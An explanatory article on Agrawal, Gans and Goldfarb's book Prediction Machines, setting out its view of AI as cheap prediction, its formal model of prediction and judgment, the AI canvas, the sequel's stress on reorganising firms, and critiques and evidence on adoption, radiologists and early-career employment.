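# Prediction Machines: Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument that AI is cheap prediction

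## The argument: cheaper prediction makes judgment, data and action more valuable

*Prediction Machines: The Simple Economics of Artificial Intelligence* is a book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Harvard Business Review Press published it in April 2018 and an updated edition in November 2022. They treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the price of prediction and use elementary economics to work out what should happen to the things people use alongside it. They conclude that human forecasting skill will lose value, while data, the ability to act and what they call judgment will gain value. Others have since disputed how much cheaper prediction helps firms, what it means for workers, and whether humans will remain the ones who exercise judgment.

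Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb came to the subject through start-ups. In September 2012 Agrawal launched the Creative Destruction Lab at the Rotman School, a programme for young science-based companies. Gans became its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist. The Lab charges no fee and takes no shares. Every eight weeks a group of experienced entrepreneurs and investors sets each company three objectives. If none of them will commit more time to a company, it drops out of the sessions.

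In an interview with the Rotman School of Management (2018), Agrawal traced the Lab's interest in AI to two events. Chematria (now Atomwise), a company in the Lab's first intake, was using a new AI technique to search for drugs. Around the same time, a team of Toronto graduate students won ImageNet, a contest in which computers name the objects in photographs, by such a wide margin that all the finalists a year later were using the team's method. The Lab then opened a stream for AI companies, despite objections that there were too few to fill it, and admitted 100 in 2017. When the book appeared, the Rotman School presented it as the authors' bridge between the technologists they had met through the Lab and people who run businesses.

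### What the authors mean by prediction

Most of the AI in those companies was machine learning. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to find the apples in a basket of groceries. Rules about colour and shape work at first, but other things are also round and red, so the programmer has to keep adding exceptions. With machine learning, the programmer instead gives the computer a very large number of pictures labelled with the objects in them. The software learns which colours, textures and surroundings tend to go with the word "apple", and uses those correlations to estimate whether a new picture contains one. The mathematics is decades old and closely related to the regression analysis that economists routinely use. Faster computers, cheaper storage, more data and better algorithms made machine learning good enough to sell.

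*What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) defines prediction as using information one has to generate information one did not have before. This definition covers the present as well as the future. A bank that estimates whether a borrower will default is predicting, and so is a doctor who infers from symptoms a disease the patient already has.

### The argument in three steps

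The argument relies on the economic concepts of complements and substitutes. When coffee gets cheaper, people drink more of it. They also want more cream and sugar, which are complements, and less tea, which is a substitute. Goldfarb used this example in a talk that The Waiter's Pad (2018) wrote up, and asked the audience what the cream and sugar of prediction might be.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb set out most of the argument in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, published in November 2016. The article begins with the claim that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, and hence of goods and services that depend on it. Cost here means cost at a given quality, so gains in accuracy count too. According to an extract from the book in Outlook Business, the best methods caught about 80% of fraudulent credit card transactions in the late 1990s, 90–95% in 2000 and 98–99.9% by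 the time of the book. Going from 98% to 99.9% cuts the number of missed frauds by a factor of twenty.

The second step is that when an input becomes cheap, people find new uses for it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give the example of computers, which made arithmetic cheap. Governments and armies first used them for censuses and ballistics tables. Later, cheap arithmetic spread to photography, which had relied on chemistry until engineers found that they could make pictures by calculation. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb see driving as a similar case. Engineers had long tried to program driverless vehicles with rules such as "if an object approaches, slow down". This worked in warehouses but failed on city streets, where there were too many possible situations to list. They made progress when they turned the task into a single prediction of what a human driver would do. They put cameras and other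 sensors on cars, recorded people driving, and trained software to predict the driver's next move from the sensor data.

Cheap prediction changes the value of other things. As digital cameras spread, film chemicals became less valuable and camera software more valuable. The closest substitute for a machine's prediction is a person's, and the book uses London taxi drivers to show how a person's prediction can lose value. Drivers of the city's black cabs spend about three years memorising its streets, which is known as learning the Knowledge. Navigation apps did not make them worse at the job, according to the extract in the magazine of ICAEW, the English accountancy institute. But the apps made millions of other drivers nearly as good, and the number of black-cab rides fell. Those other drivers could already steer and see, and these abilities became more valuable once apps gave them the route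 for free.

### The parts of a decision

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb identify the complements of prediction by breaking a decision into parts. The 2016 article uses the example of a patient who sees a doctor about a pain. The data are X-rays and blood tests. The prediction is the diagnosis, along with a forecast of how each treatment would turn out. Judgment is weighing the treatments against the patient's age, family and dislike of side effects. The action is giving the treatment, and the outcome is whether the patient recovers. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*, Agrawal adds feedback, since a firm that records outcomes can use them to improve the next prediction. The book's "AI canvas", a one-page form for managers, is based on this breakdown.

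Prediction machines need data to run, so cheaper prediction makes data more valuable. It also makes action more valuable, because a forecast produces no value by itself. One company at the Lab had built an accurate system for forecasting demand for yogurt and other perishable food, but Agrawal said it was worth nothing until a grocer used it to decide how much to order.

Judgment is the least obvious of the three, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb do not always use the word in the same way. Strictly, it means working out the payoff of an action, or how much each possible result is worth. A bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent has to compare the harm of refusing an honest customer with the harm of paying a thief, and it cannot do that from the probability of fraud alone. If it knew for certain, it would hardly need judgment. In their articles for managers, however, judgment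 also includes ethics, emotional support, creativity and mentoring staff. These may well become more valuable too, but their formal argument covers only payoffs, so it gives little support to the wider claim.

### The model

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) makes the argument formally. Textbook decision theory assumes that people know what every result is worth to them and are unsure only about the state of the world. They see a signal s and choose the action x that gives the highest average of u(x, θ), the payoff from x in state θ, over the states that s leaves possible. In the paper's model, u is not known in advance, and somebody has to discover it by thinking about one state at a time, which takes effort. This work of learning the payoffs is judgment, while prediction gives knowledge of the state.

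Deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk shows how prediction and judgment interact. The figures here are illustrative, adapted from an example in the book, with the chance of rain set at 30% instead of the book's 25%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 whether or not it rains. Going without one is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
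| Payoffs not worked out | 8 | 8 |
| Payoffs worked out | 8 | 9.4 |

Someone who has never worked out what going without an umbrella is worth always carries one and gets 8. A forecast does not help, because this person does not know how to use it. If the person works out the payoffs but has no forecast, going without is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. That is less than 8, so the person still carries the umbrella and gains nothing from this judgment. With a perfect forecast, the person leaves the umbrella at home on dry days and takes it on wet ones, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The forecast therefore raises the value of judgment from 0 to 1.4.

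In this example, prediction and judgment are each worthless without the other, which makes them complements. Gans (2018) gives the same intuition in *Prediction and Judgment*, a set of conference slides, but marks it "not quite true". Judgment can be useful alone when it reveals an action that is best in every state. For example, a walker who realises that getting wet is no hardship, and that going without an umbrella is worth 10 whether or not it rains, needs neither the umbrella nor the forecast.

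The full model allows for both kinds of discovery. A safe action always pays S, and a risky action pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. There are two states of the world, and in each the risky action has a probability v of being the kind that pays R. The authors assume that a person who knows nothing plays safe, which requires vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S. They also assume that, like the walker who compared 7 with 8, a person who finds the risky action good in one state and bad in the other will still play safe unless a forecast arrives.

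Thinking takes time. Each period spent on a state has a probability λ of settling the payoff there, and a reward that comes one period later is worth only a fraction δ as much. The two combine into a single measure of how easy judgment is:

q = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

(The paper writes q as λ̂.) If thinking is instant, q equals 1. If it succeeds half the time and each period of delay reduces the payoff by 5%, q is about 0.95. With a forecast, the decision-maker can think about only the state that will occur, for an expected payoff of q(vR + (1 − v)S). Without one, the decision-maker may have to think through both states and be delayed twice.

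What happens next depends on q. Take the umbrella payoffs again (S = 8, R = 10, r = 0), with one state 70% likely, and suppose that before any thinking the risky action is as likely as not to be the good kind in each state. These figures too are only an illustration:

- Below a q of about 0.89, thinking is too slow to be worth the wait even with a forecast. People play safe, and neither prediction nor judgment has any value.
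- Between 0.89 and 0.96, people think when they have a forecast and otherwise do not bother. Over this range the value of a perfect forecast climbs from 0 to about 0.65, so prediction and judgment are complements.
- Above 0.96, people think whether or not they have a forecast. The value of the forecast now drops, to 0.5 when thinking is instant, and the two are substitutes.

According to the paper's abstract, prediction and judgment are complements provided judgment is "not too difficult". The second proposition adds a limit that the abstract omits, which is that they become substitutes once judgment is easy enough. This is because a person without a forecast applies judgment to both states, so better judgment helps them more than it helps someone who already knows which state is coming. Where people can settle the payoffs quickly, better forecasts can therefore reduce the value of further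 skill at judging, so the slogan that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable is stronger than the theorem behind it.

Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless regard prediction and judgment as complements in the more natural case, because few real decisions have only two states. The more situations a choice has to cover, the less likely one action is best in all of them, and the more a person without forecasts relies on a default. An extended version of the model has many states, and the machine can identify some of them but cannot tell the rest apart. Each additional state it learns to identify adds a situation in which thinking about payoffs is worthwhile. When the world grows more complicated and the machine does not improve, prediction and judgment both lose value.

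The result is less reassuring for people once automation is considered. Some states come up so often that somebody has already worked out the best response and can write it into software, so nobody needs to judge them afresh. No machine can tell certain other states apart, so the best anyone can do is follow a default, which software can do as well as a person. Human judgment is needed only for states that a machine can recognise but that are too uncommon for anyone to have settled the response. Better prediction adds to this group and so creates human work, but it also lets firms study what people do in these states and program it, which removes the work. The model does not determine which effect is larger, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concede that the most complex tasks may be more open to automation than simpler ones.

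Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect employers to rely more on subjective assessments of performance, and less on objective measures, as prediction improves. An employment contract can specify in advance what to do in situations the firm could program, but it cannot specify judgment.

All of this assumes that only people can judge. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that, outside closed environments, an AI could not discover what people value. Whether that is still true is a separate dispute.

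### Is AI prediction at all?

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff of Boston University raised an earlier objection to the book's premise. *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?* (Kotlikoff 2022), his review for the Journal of Economic Literature, recommends the book but calls it chilling. In the October 2019 draft, Kotlikoff quotes the book's statement that "the current generation of AI provides tools for prediction and little else" and complains that nobody can check this claim because Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb never define AI. He defines it as a set of tools for calculating, for storing and retrieving earlier calculations, and for using them to guide machines and people. Under this definition, prediction is one kind of calculation among many.

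Kotlikoff's main example is route-finding. There are finitely many routes between two places, and older navigation systems could compute the shortest and give directions without predicting anything. Newer ones also forecast congestion, which he considers useful but less fundamental. His second example is the checkout machines that have been replacing staff at CVS, the American pharmacy chain. He expects scanners to replace the machines in turn by recording exactly what each customer carries out of the shop. His third is payment by mobile phone in Chinese cities, which brings street traders into the banking system and within reach of the tax authorities. He thinks this could matter more to the world economy than driverless vehicles. He suspects that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb overlook such technologies because their Lab selects companies that sell predictions, but he allows that they "may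 very well be right" about new work in AI.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb could reply that their broad definition of prediction, using information one has to produce information one doesn't have, covers these cases, but it would also cover arithmetic. The old navigation system uses a map to find the shortest route, which one did not have. A shop that identifies goods from camera images is making estimates, as the apple-finding software does, even if it is almost always right. But adding up a column of figures also produces information one did not have. If that is prediction, there is no longer a contrast between the computers that made arithmetic cheap and the AI that makes prediction cheap. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb don't accept this themselves, since they say in their 2018 paper that the rule-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s was not prediction technology.

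The book's argument needs only the narrower claim that prediction is what has recently become cheap. Shortest-route software and barcode scanners were already cheap, and Kotlikoff's point that new programs contain old ones does not affect a claim about a change in cost. His point about mobile payments still holds, because software that predicts nothing may transform an economy, and the book's framework does little to explain it. Generative AI, which became widespread after the first edition, fits the narrower claim at least in its mechanics, because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In an article from the Rotman School of Management, Goldfarb calls it a prediction machine at its core.

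Kotlikoff also argues that if every driver follows the same navigation app, the road it recommends fills up and its forecast becomes wrong. Eventually several routes take equally long, and he says drivers could then choose among them at random with the old technology. That holds only while traffic is steady, since an accident changes which routes are equal and somebody has to predict the new pattern. The argument bears more on the 2018 model than on the definition, because the model has a single decision-maker whose actions do not alter the state being predicted. Its authors leave the case of many decision-makers for future work.

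## The advice to firms, and what holds firms back

*Prediction Machines* is mainly a book for managers, and much of it is advice on what a firm should do once prediction is cheap. The advice starts with single decisions and works up to the firm's overall strategy. By 2022, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had concluded that they misjudged what stops firms from benefiting from AI.

### The AI canvas

The AI canvas splits one decision into seven boxes. In *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) fill it in for a company that monitors home burglar alarms. The example comes from Craig Campbell, the head of a start-up selling such a product. When a home alarm goes off, there is no intruder more than 97% of the time. Each time, the company has to decide whether to send a guard, phone the owner or do nothing.

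| Box | What the firm writes in it | Home alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What it needs to know | Whether a stranger set off the alarm |
| Judgment | What each right and wrong response is worth | The cost of a wasted visit, the cost of ignoring a burglar, the household's privacy |
| Action | What it can do with the prediction | Send a guard, call the owner, look in remotely, or ignore the alarm |
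| Outcome | How it will know whether it chose well | Whether there was an intruder, and whether the response fitted |
| Input data | What the machine needs at the moment of decision | Motion and camera readings from the house |
| Training data | Past cases from which to build the machine | Earlier alarms, with the sensor readings and the true cause |
| Feedback data | Results from use, from which to improve it | New alarms, in a wider range of houses |

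An ordinary motion sensor is a crude prediction machine, since it predicts a burglar whenever something moves. A camera that recognises the family and the dog can do better, but the value of better prediction depends on the judgment box. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a guard's visit costs $50 and prevents all damage, that 3 alarms in 100 are real, and that a new camera system cuts those 100 alarms to 10, including all 3 real ones.

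If an undisturbed burglar does $1,000 of damage, answering every alarm costs $5,000 and ignoring every alarm costs $3,000, so without the cameras the company does best to ignore them all. With the cameras, it sends 10 guards for $500 and saves $2,500. If a burglar does $10,000 of damage, the company would answer every alarm without the cameras, so the cameras save it $4,500. If a burglar does only $100 of damage, the company ignores every alarm with or without the cameras, so the cameras are worth nothing.

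Privacy is harder to quantify. Some households would rather put up with false alarms than have many cameras in the house, and the firm has to decide how to weigh the two before it chooses what kind of machine to build. The canvas doesn't cover whether a firm should build the machine or buy one. A more important limitation turned out to be that it deals with only one decision at a time.

### From tasks to strategy

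A large firm makes too many decisions to fill in a canvas for each. In McKinsey Quarterly, Agrawal advises executives to break the firm's work into tasks, pick out those that depend heavily on prediction, estimate the return on building a machine for each, and rank them. He expects many of the resulting tools to raise earnings or productivity by perhaps 1% to 10%.

Managers also have to specify what they want to predict, which many have never done. Business schools say they want "the best students" without deciding whether that means grades, social skills or something else, and nobody can train a machine on an objective that vague. Agrawal warns against overruling a good machine out of habit. He cites studies in which the people an AI picked for a job outperformed the recruiters' picks after 12, 18 and 24 months, and says recruiters still often override such recommendations.

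The canvas helps a firm decide which data to own. A firm may need to acquire training data only once, but it needs input data for every prediction and feedback data for every improvement. If another company controls the input and feedback data, it can hold up the firm's whole system. Established firms have an advantage because they often also control the action taken on the prediction. A grocer that orders its own yogurt learns each week how much went unsold, whereas a start-up that only sells forecasts has to ask the grocer for that data.

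A firm without good training data can release a mediocre machine early and let it learn from customers. The machine will make more mistakes in the meantime, so the case for early release is weaker when a mistake could mean a missed burglar or a car crash than when it means a bad shopping recommendation, which does almost no harm.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb combine these considerations in a thought experiment, *How AI Could Change Amazon* (2017). By their count, they bought about one in twenty of the items that Amazon recommended to them. They ask the reader to imagine Amazon's engineers turning up the accuracy of these recommendations like the volume on a speaker. At some point it becomes more profitable for Amazon to ship things before customers order them. Amazon sends a box of things the customer will probably want, the customer keeps some, and a truck collects the rest each week. Amazon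 gains sales that would have gone to a competitor, and sales of things that the customer would never have got round to buying.

A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose Amazon earns $10 on each item a customer keeps and loses $5 on each return. If customers keep one item in a box of twenty, Amazon loses $85. If they keep six, it still loses $10, but if they keep seven, it makes $5. Improving accuracy from one item to six therefore gives Amazon no reason to change its business, but at seven it becomes profitable to ship items before customers order them. The real threshold would be higher, because customers would have ordered some of those seven items anyway.

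Amazon might still start before the threshold and accept losses for a while, since it could use the returns to train its software on what people don't want, and rivals would struggle to catch up. Agrawal and colleagues warn that "adopting too early could be costly, but adopting too late could be fatal." They therefore tell executives to form a view of how fast prediction accuracy will improve in their own industry, and give examples of companies that had already invested on the basis of such a view. General Motors paid over $1 billion for the self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016, and Ford put $1 billion into another, Argo AI, in 2017. Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. The advice offers managers little help in estimating how fast accuracy will improve.

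### How managers and policymakers took the book

The book found readers well beyond business schools. The Economist listed it among the five best books for understanding AI. A February 2019 review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, recommended it to readers interested in military strategy as a way of cutting through the hype. Kotlikoff had doubts about the definition of AI and thought the book's main point was "commonsense", but he called the book a must-read for business leaders. Katsomitros, in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, reports that several leading names in Silicon Valley adopted the view of AI as prediction.

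The White House later drew on the sequel, *Power and Prediction*, in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb try to explain why AI's benefits were so slow to arrive. *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 Economic Report of the President, cites the three economists in its first paragraph. It takes from them the idea that AI is in "the between times", the book's phrase for the period when people have seen what a technology can do but are far from getting the full benefit.

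### Why the authors changed their minds

The IET, the British-based engineers' institution, reviewed *Power and Prediction: The Disruptive Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Its reviewer quoted the sentence "We were wrong" from the preface, but thought this might be too harsh. Agrawal explained the mistake to Katsomitros: "We had focused on the supply side and we underappreciated demand." Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had expected firms to adopt AI as prediction got better and cheaper. In practice, only firms that could add a prediction without changing anything else adopted it quickly.

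The book calls this a point solution. According to *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, an article about the book, a point solution improves an existing procedure, and an application solution creates a new one. A firm can adopt either without changing the system around it. A system solution improves or creates procedures by changing other procedures that depend on them. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution because the bank already had someone checking for fraud.

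Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb compare AI with electricity. Factory owners first treated electric power as a cheaper steam engine. Entrepreneurs took about four decades to see that they could lay out factories differently because machines no longer had to stand near their source of power.

The difficulty is that existing systems are full of arrangements for coping with bad predictions, and people have stopped noticing what they are for. At airports, for example, passengers can't be sure how long the roads or the security queue will take, so they follow a rule about arriving early and then have to wait. Airports have built shops, restaurants and art galleries to make the wait pleasant. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) point out that private terminals for the very rich are surprisingly bare. A private plane leaves when its passengers turn up, so nobody needs entertaining. Arrival halls are also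 bare, because arriving passengers have no flight to wait for.

An app that predicted traffic, queues and the actual departure time would let ordinary passengers arrive just before they had to board. As a point solution, it might save them hours. But passengers care less about those hours when the terminal is more comfortable, so the airport's investment in comfort lowers the app's value. Airports also earn money from people who wait, and Agrawal and colleagues doubt that airports would want to make security queues predictable.

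In other cases many rules depend on one another. *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans, gives the example of software that predicts what each pupil should study next. Schools group children by age because they can't easily tell what each child is ready for. A quick pupil who uses the software finishes the year's mathematics early but then can't move on, because the teacher trained to teach that year's syllabus. The software would be far more useful in a school where children stayed with their age group socially but had different tutors for each subject. To work this way, a school would have to change its timetable, staffing and teacher training more or less together.

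People who would lose from such changes can block them. Agrawal told Katsomitros that managers earn bonuses and promotions under the existing arrangements, and he compared their reaction to a body rejecting a transplanted organ. He said that in most cases a new company makes the change instead.

The first book did address reorganisation. The 2017 article says that Amazon would have to build a returns business if it shipped goods before anyone ordered them. But in that account, more accurate prediction triggers the change and the reorganisation follows almost automatically. By 2023 the emphasis had moved to the reorganisation itself. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance and Protection* (2023), a set of conference slides, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb compare Amazon's recommendation engine with "ship without shopping" to ask what organisational changes AI requires. They also cite a conjecture, which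 they credit to Bresnahan, that organisations will adopt AI if they are modular, meaning that one part can change without disrupting the others.

Harvard Business Review Press published the updated edition of *Prediction Machines* the same autumn as its sequel, *Power and Prediction*. According to the publisher, the new material covers how the book's argument had played out since 2018, how prediction fits into decision-making, and what quantum computing might mean for business. The central argument did not change. According to the IET, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say in the sequel's preface that their economic model "remains useful". But they had changed their minds about how quickly firms could act on it.

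### Bryan on organisational bottlenecks

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the Rotman School, reached a similar verdict in a review essay on seven books about AI, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2026. A blog post on the essay, *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025), quotes him as saying that *Prediction Machines* and its sequel offer "a particularly compelling framework". Bryan is a colleague of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb and helps run their Creative Destruction Lab.

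He discussed the essay on Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI. He thinks the basic economics in the older books has held up well, including their account of where bottlenecks would arise, and he was struck by how little most books from 2023 to 2025 added. But he said the main obstacle to getting value from AI is fitting it into organisations, and that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would now agree. He thinks organisational bottlenecks matter more today partly because people are giving AI more complex tasks.

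Bryan's argument starts from complements. When a product needs many steps, speeding up some of them leaves the rest to set the pace. If AI eliminated half the hours in a process and left the other half unchanged, the firm could at most double its output per hour, however good the AI became. Bryan recalled visiting an AI lab a couple of years earlier, where he and other economists predicted that AI would add less than 1% a year to productivity through 2030. They agreed with the lab's scientists about the technology but not about the other factors that determine its effect on productivity.

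One of the hosts, Andrey Fradkin, objected that new technologies now spread much faster than they used to, and that almost everyone has already tried AI. Bryan answered that this is only the first of four stages:

1. Individuals use the technology to do their existing tasks, as when a programmer writes code with AI.
2. An organisation uses it for an existing task, which may mean changing rules such as how it buys software.
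3. An organisation takes on a new task that the technology has made worthwhile. Bryan had not met a single large established organisation that had done this for anything important.
4. A new task also requires outsiders, such as suppliers or regulators, to change. Shipping containers and driverless taxis belong here.

The airport example belongs at the last stage, since the app's maker, the airport and the airlines would all have to act. On Bryan's account, we can learn very little about how far firms have got from figures showing that hundreds of millions of people use AI.

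### What firms gain with and without reorganising

Some of the best evidence so far comes from Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups around the world. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. The researchers then randomly assigned some firms to study cases of companies that had reorganised their work, teams and business models around AI, and the rest to attend workshops on general entrepreneurship. Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, any difference between them should come from the case studies.

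The firms that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms did, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted no more staff than the other firms, and 39.5% less outside investment.

These are large effects for a few case studies, and they should be interpreted with some care. The revenue gains were greatest at the 90th percentile and above, so a minority of very successful firms accounts for much of the result. Many of the revenue figures were probably also small. One of the successes that the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes went from no revenue to $40,000 over the ten-week programme.

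The experiment also gives some support to both of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's books. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to solving what they call the mapping problem, which is discovering where in a firm's work AI creates value. That is close to the advice in *Prediction Machines* (2018) to go through the firm's tasks and look for places where prediction would help. But the examples that prompted firms to search were about reorganisation, and firms that had only the tools and the training found fewer uses. The experiment can't separate the value of spotting a use from the value of rebuilding the firm around it. It also provides little evidence about the obstacles in *Power and Prediction*, because a start-up has few old rules to undo and few managers with bonuses to protect.

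The evidence for large established firms is weaker and less encouraging. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores America's biggest listed companies on how deeply they use AI. In 2025, 21% of them had built AI into their business processes or used it to produce goods and deliver services. The study finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. For firms at the second-highest level of adoption, all six estimates are slightly negative, and only one differs from zero even by a lenient statistical test.

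One would expect this if most of those firms had bought point solutions, but other explanations fit too. The comparison is not an experiment, and firms that adopt AI differ from the rest in many ways. Revenue per employee also misses savings on anything other than staff. And a firm halfway through rebuilding its procedures may do worse before it does better.

### Little guidance for a bigger change

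Bryan's essay makes a harsher criticism, that most of the books he reviews explain how to use AI in today's economy but give policymakers little help with the much larger changes that many AI researchers expect. The exception is *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicts very rapid progress. In a passage that *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* quotes, Bryan writes that its view of the future is closer to the typical view among AI researchers than more cautious accounts are. He argues that economists who want a say in policy need at least to understand it. He lists questions they have barely begun to answer, such as how to tax an economy in which a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.

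Bryan most wants an economics of AI that speeds up science, including research on AI itself. *Prediction Machines* can't account for this because it takes the falling price of prediction as given and traces the consequences. If AI does the research that makes the next AI cheaper, the fall in price depends on how people use the technology. On Justified Posteriors, Bryan said he always asks senior people at AI labs when an AI will make a discovery of major importance for building the next model. Their answers fall between 2027 and 2029.

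Bryan does not conclude that the economy is about to grow much faster. New drugs still need approval and new machines still need factories, so faster research may only move the bottleneck elsewhere. He thinks that nobody yet knows how severe these bottlenecks are, and that economists should measure them in each field.

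## Jobs, inequality and risks to society

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb turn from firms to society at the end of *Prediction Machines*. They ask five questions about AI and give each a brief answer, which Kotlikoff quotes in his review.

| Question | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Will there still be jobs? | "Yes" | Machines that predict still need people to judge, and to step in when something goes wrong |
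| Will AI increase inequality? | "Perhaps" | People who lose some tasks will compete for the rest, which may lower wages, and AI may help skilled workers most |
| Will a few large companies control everything? | "It depends" | Better predictions attract users, and their data makes the predictions better still, which favours whoever is ahead |
| Will countries give up privacy and security to help their firms compete? | "Some will" | Predictions improve with personal data, so loose privacy rules can give a country's firms an advantage |
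| Will the world end? | Readers still have time to finish the book | The AI of 2018 predicts and does little else, so superintelligence is not a pressing concern |

The book leaves three trade-offs to policy. AI should make a country richer, but most of the gains may go to a few people. Firms have more reason to build prediction machines if they can keep their data from rivals, but customers then lose the benefits of competition. Personal data improves predictions, but using it reduces privacy. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect each country to settle these trade-offs according to its citizens' preferences.

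Kotlikoff found the answers a mixture of "We don't know" and "What me worry?" He particularly wanted more on surveillance. When he was an exchange student in Germany, his host father told him that parents under the Nazis could not tell their children the truth about the regime, because a child might repeat it at school. Kotlikoff writes that governments already use AI to predict what people think and to decide whether to imprison them or deny them work because of it.

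### Why the effect on jobs is ambiguous

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) gave a fuller answer on jobs in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Journal of Economic Perspectives published a year after the book. In the subtitle they call the labour market impact "ambiguous", because most jobs involve making decisions as well as predictions, and cheaper prediction can affect the decisions in several ways.

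Cheap prediction sometimes automates a whole decision. If a bank's software predicts fraud accurately enough, the bank can let it block payments without human approval. In other cases a person still decides, but decides better and becomes more valuable, as a doctor might with a more reliable diagnosis. Cheap prediction can also create new decisions. A chemist with software that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein has to choose among candidates that no laboratory would otherwise have considered. The net effect on employment depends on how common each case is, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

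### Lost good jobs and falling demand

Kotlikoff is worried about whether there will be jobs that pay decent wages. He thinks that asking whether jobs will remain at all misses the point, because "in the end, everyone can become a cleric". When he toured a Scottish distillery, the guide proudly told his group that five computer operators now did the work of 500 people. He also points to the book's account of the mining company Rio Tinto, which had more than 70 self-driving trucks in Australia and wanted to dig, load and ship iron ore without any people.

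Kotlikoff is unimpressed by the work that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find for humans. They suggest that a self-driving school bus would need an adult to stop the children fighting, and that a convoy of self-driving trucks would need a person to guard against robbers. Kotlikoff replies that cameras could watch the children and drones could protect the trucks.

His evidence on wages is weaker. He notes that median real weekly earnings in America had risen only 7% in 40 years, but most of that period came before machine learning was good enough to sell, and he concedes that AI's precise role is unclear.

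Kotlikoff also asks who will buy the products if firms no longer employ anyone. As stated, this argument is incomplete, because the income that workers lose goes to the owners of firms, who can spend or invest it. A 2019 model that he built with Seth Benzell and two other economists has a better mechanism. In it, AI improves technology but lowers wages, so people save less and the economy invests less. Eventually there is so little capital that living standards can end up well below what they would have been without AI. The model shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely.

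### Radiologists

In 2019 Kotlikoff made one prediction specific enough to check, writing that radiologists were "headed for the dustbin" and that nobody could safely choose the profession any more. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

Fortune's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers took an average of 130 days to fill a vacancy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the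 ultimate case study*. The number of radiologists has grown even though 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices that American regulators have approved are for radiology.

Kotlikoff also said that the job title might be quaint "in a few decades", which could still prove right. But his career advice was bad, because someone who took it in 2019 would have missed a shortage.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's framework explains part of this. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Cheaper and faster imaging also increased demand, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If demand had stayed flat, hospitals could have used the same tools to employ fewer people.

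Radiologists' jobs depend on the law as well as on what the machines can do. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and that it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that an AI missed. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he knows of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, and suspects that treating jobs as bundles of tasks leaves something out. He may be overstating this, since software that reads images can't carry out a procedure, but his point is fair for the large part of the job that consists of reading scans.

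### What the employment data show

Radiologists are senior, scarce and legally protected, but the most worrying evidence is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider, to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It controlled for shocks to individual firms, such as company-wide staff cuts. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

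The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mainly use it to assist workers.

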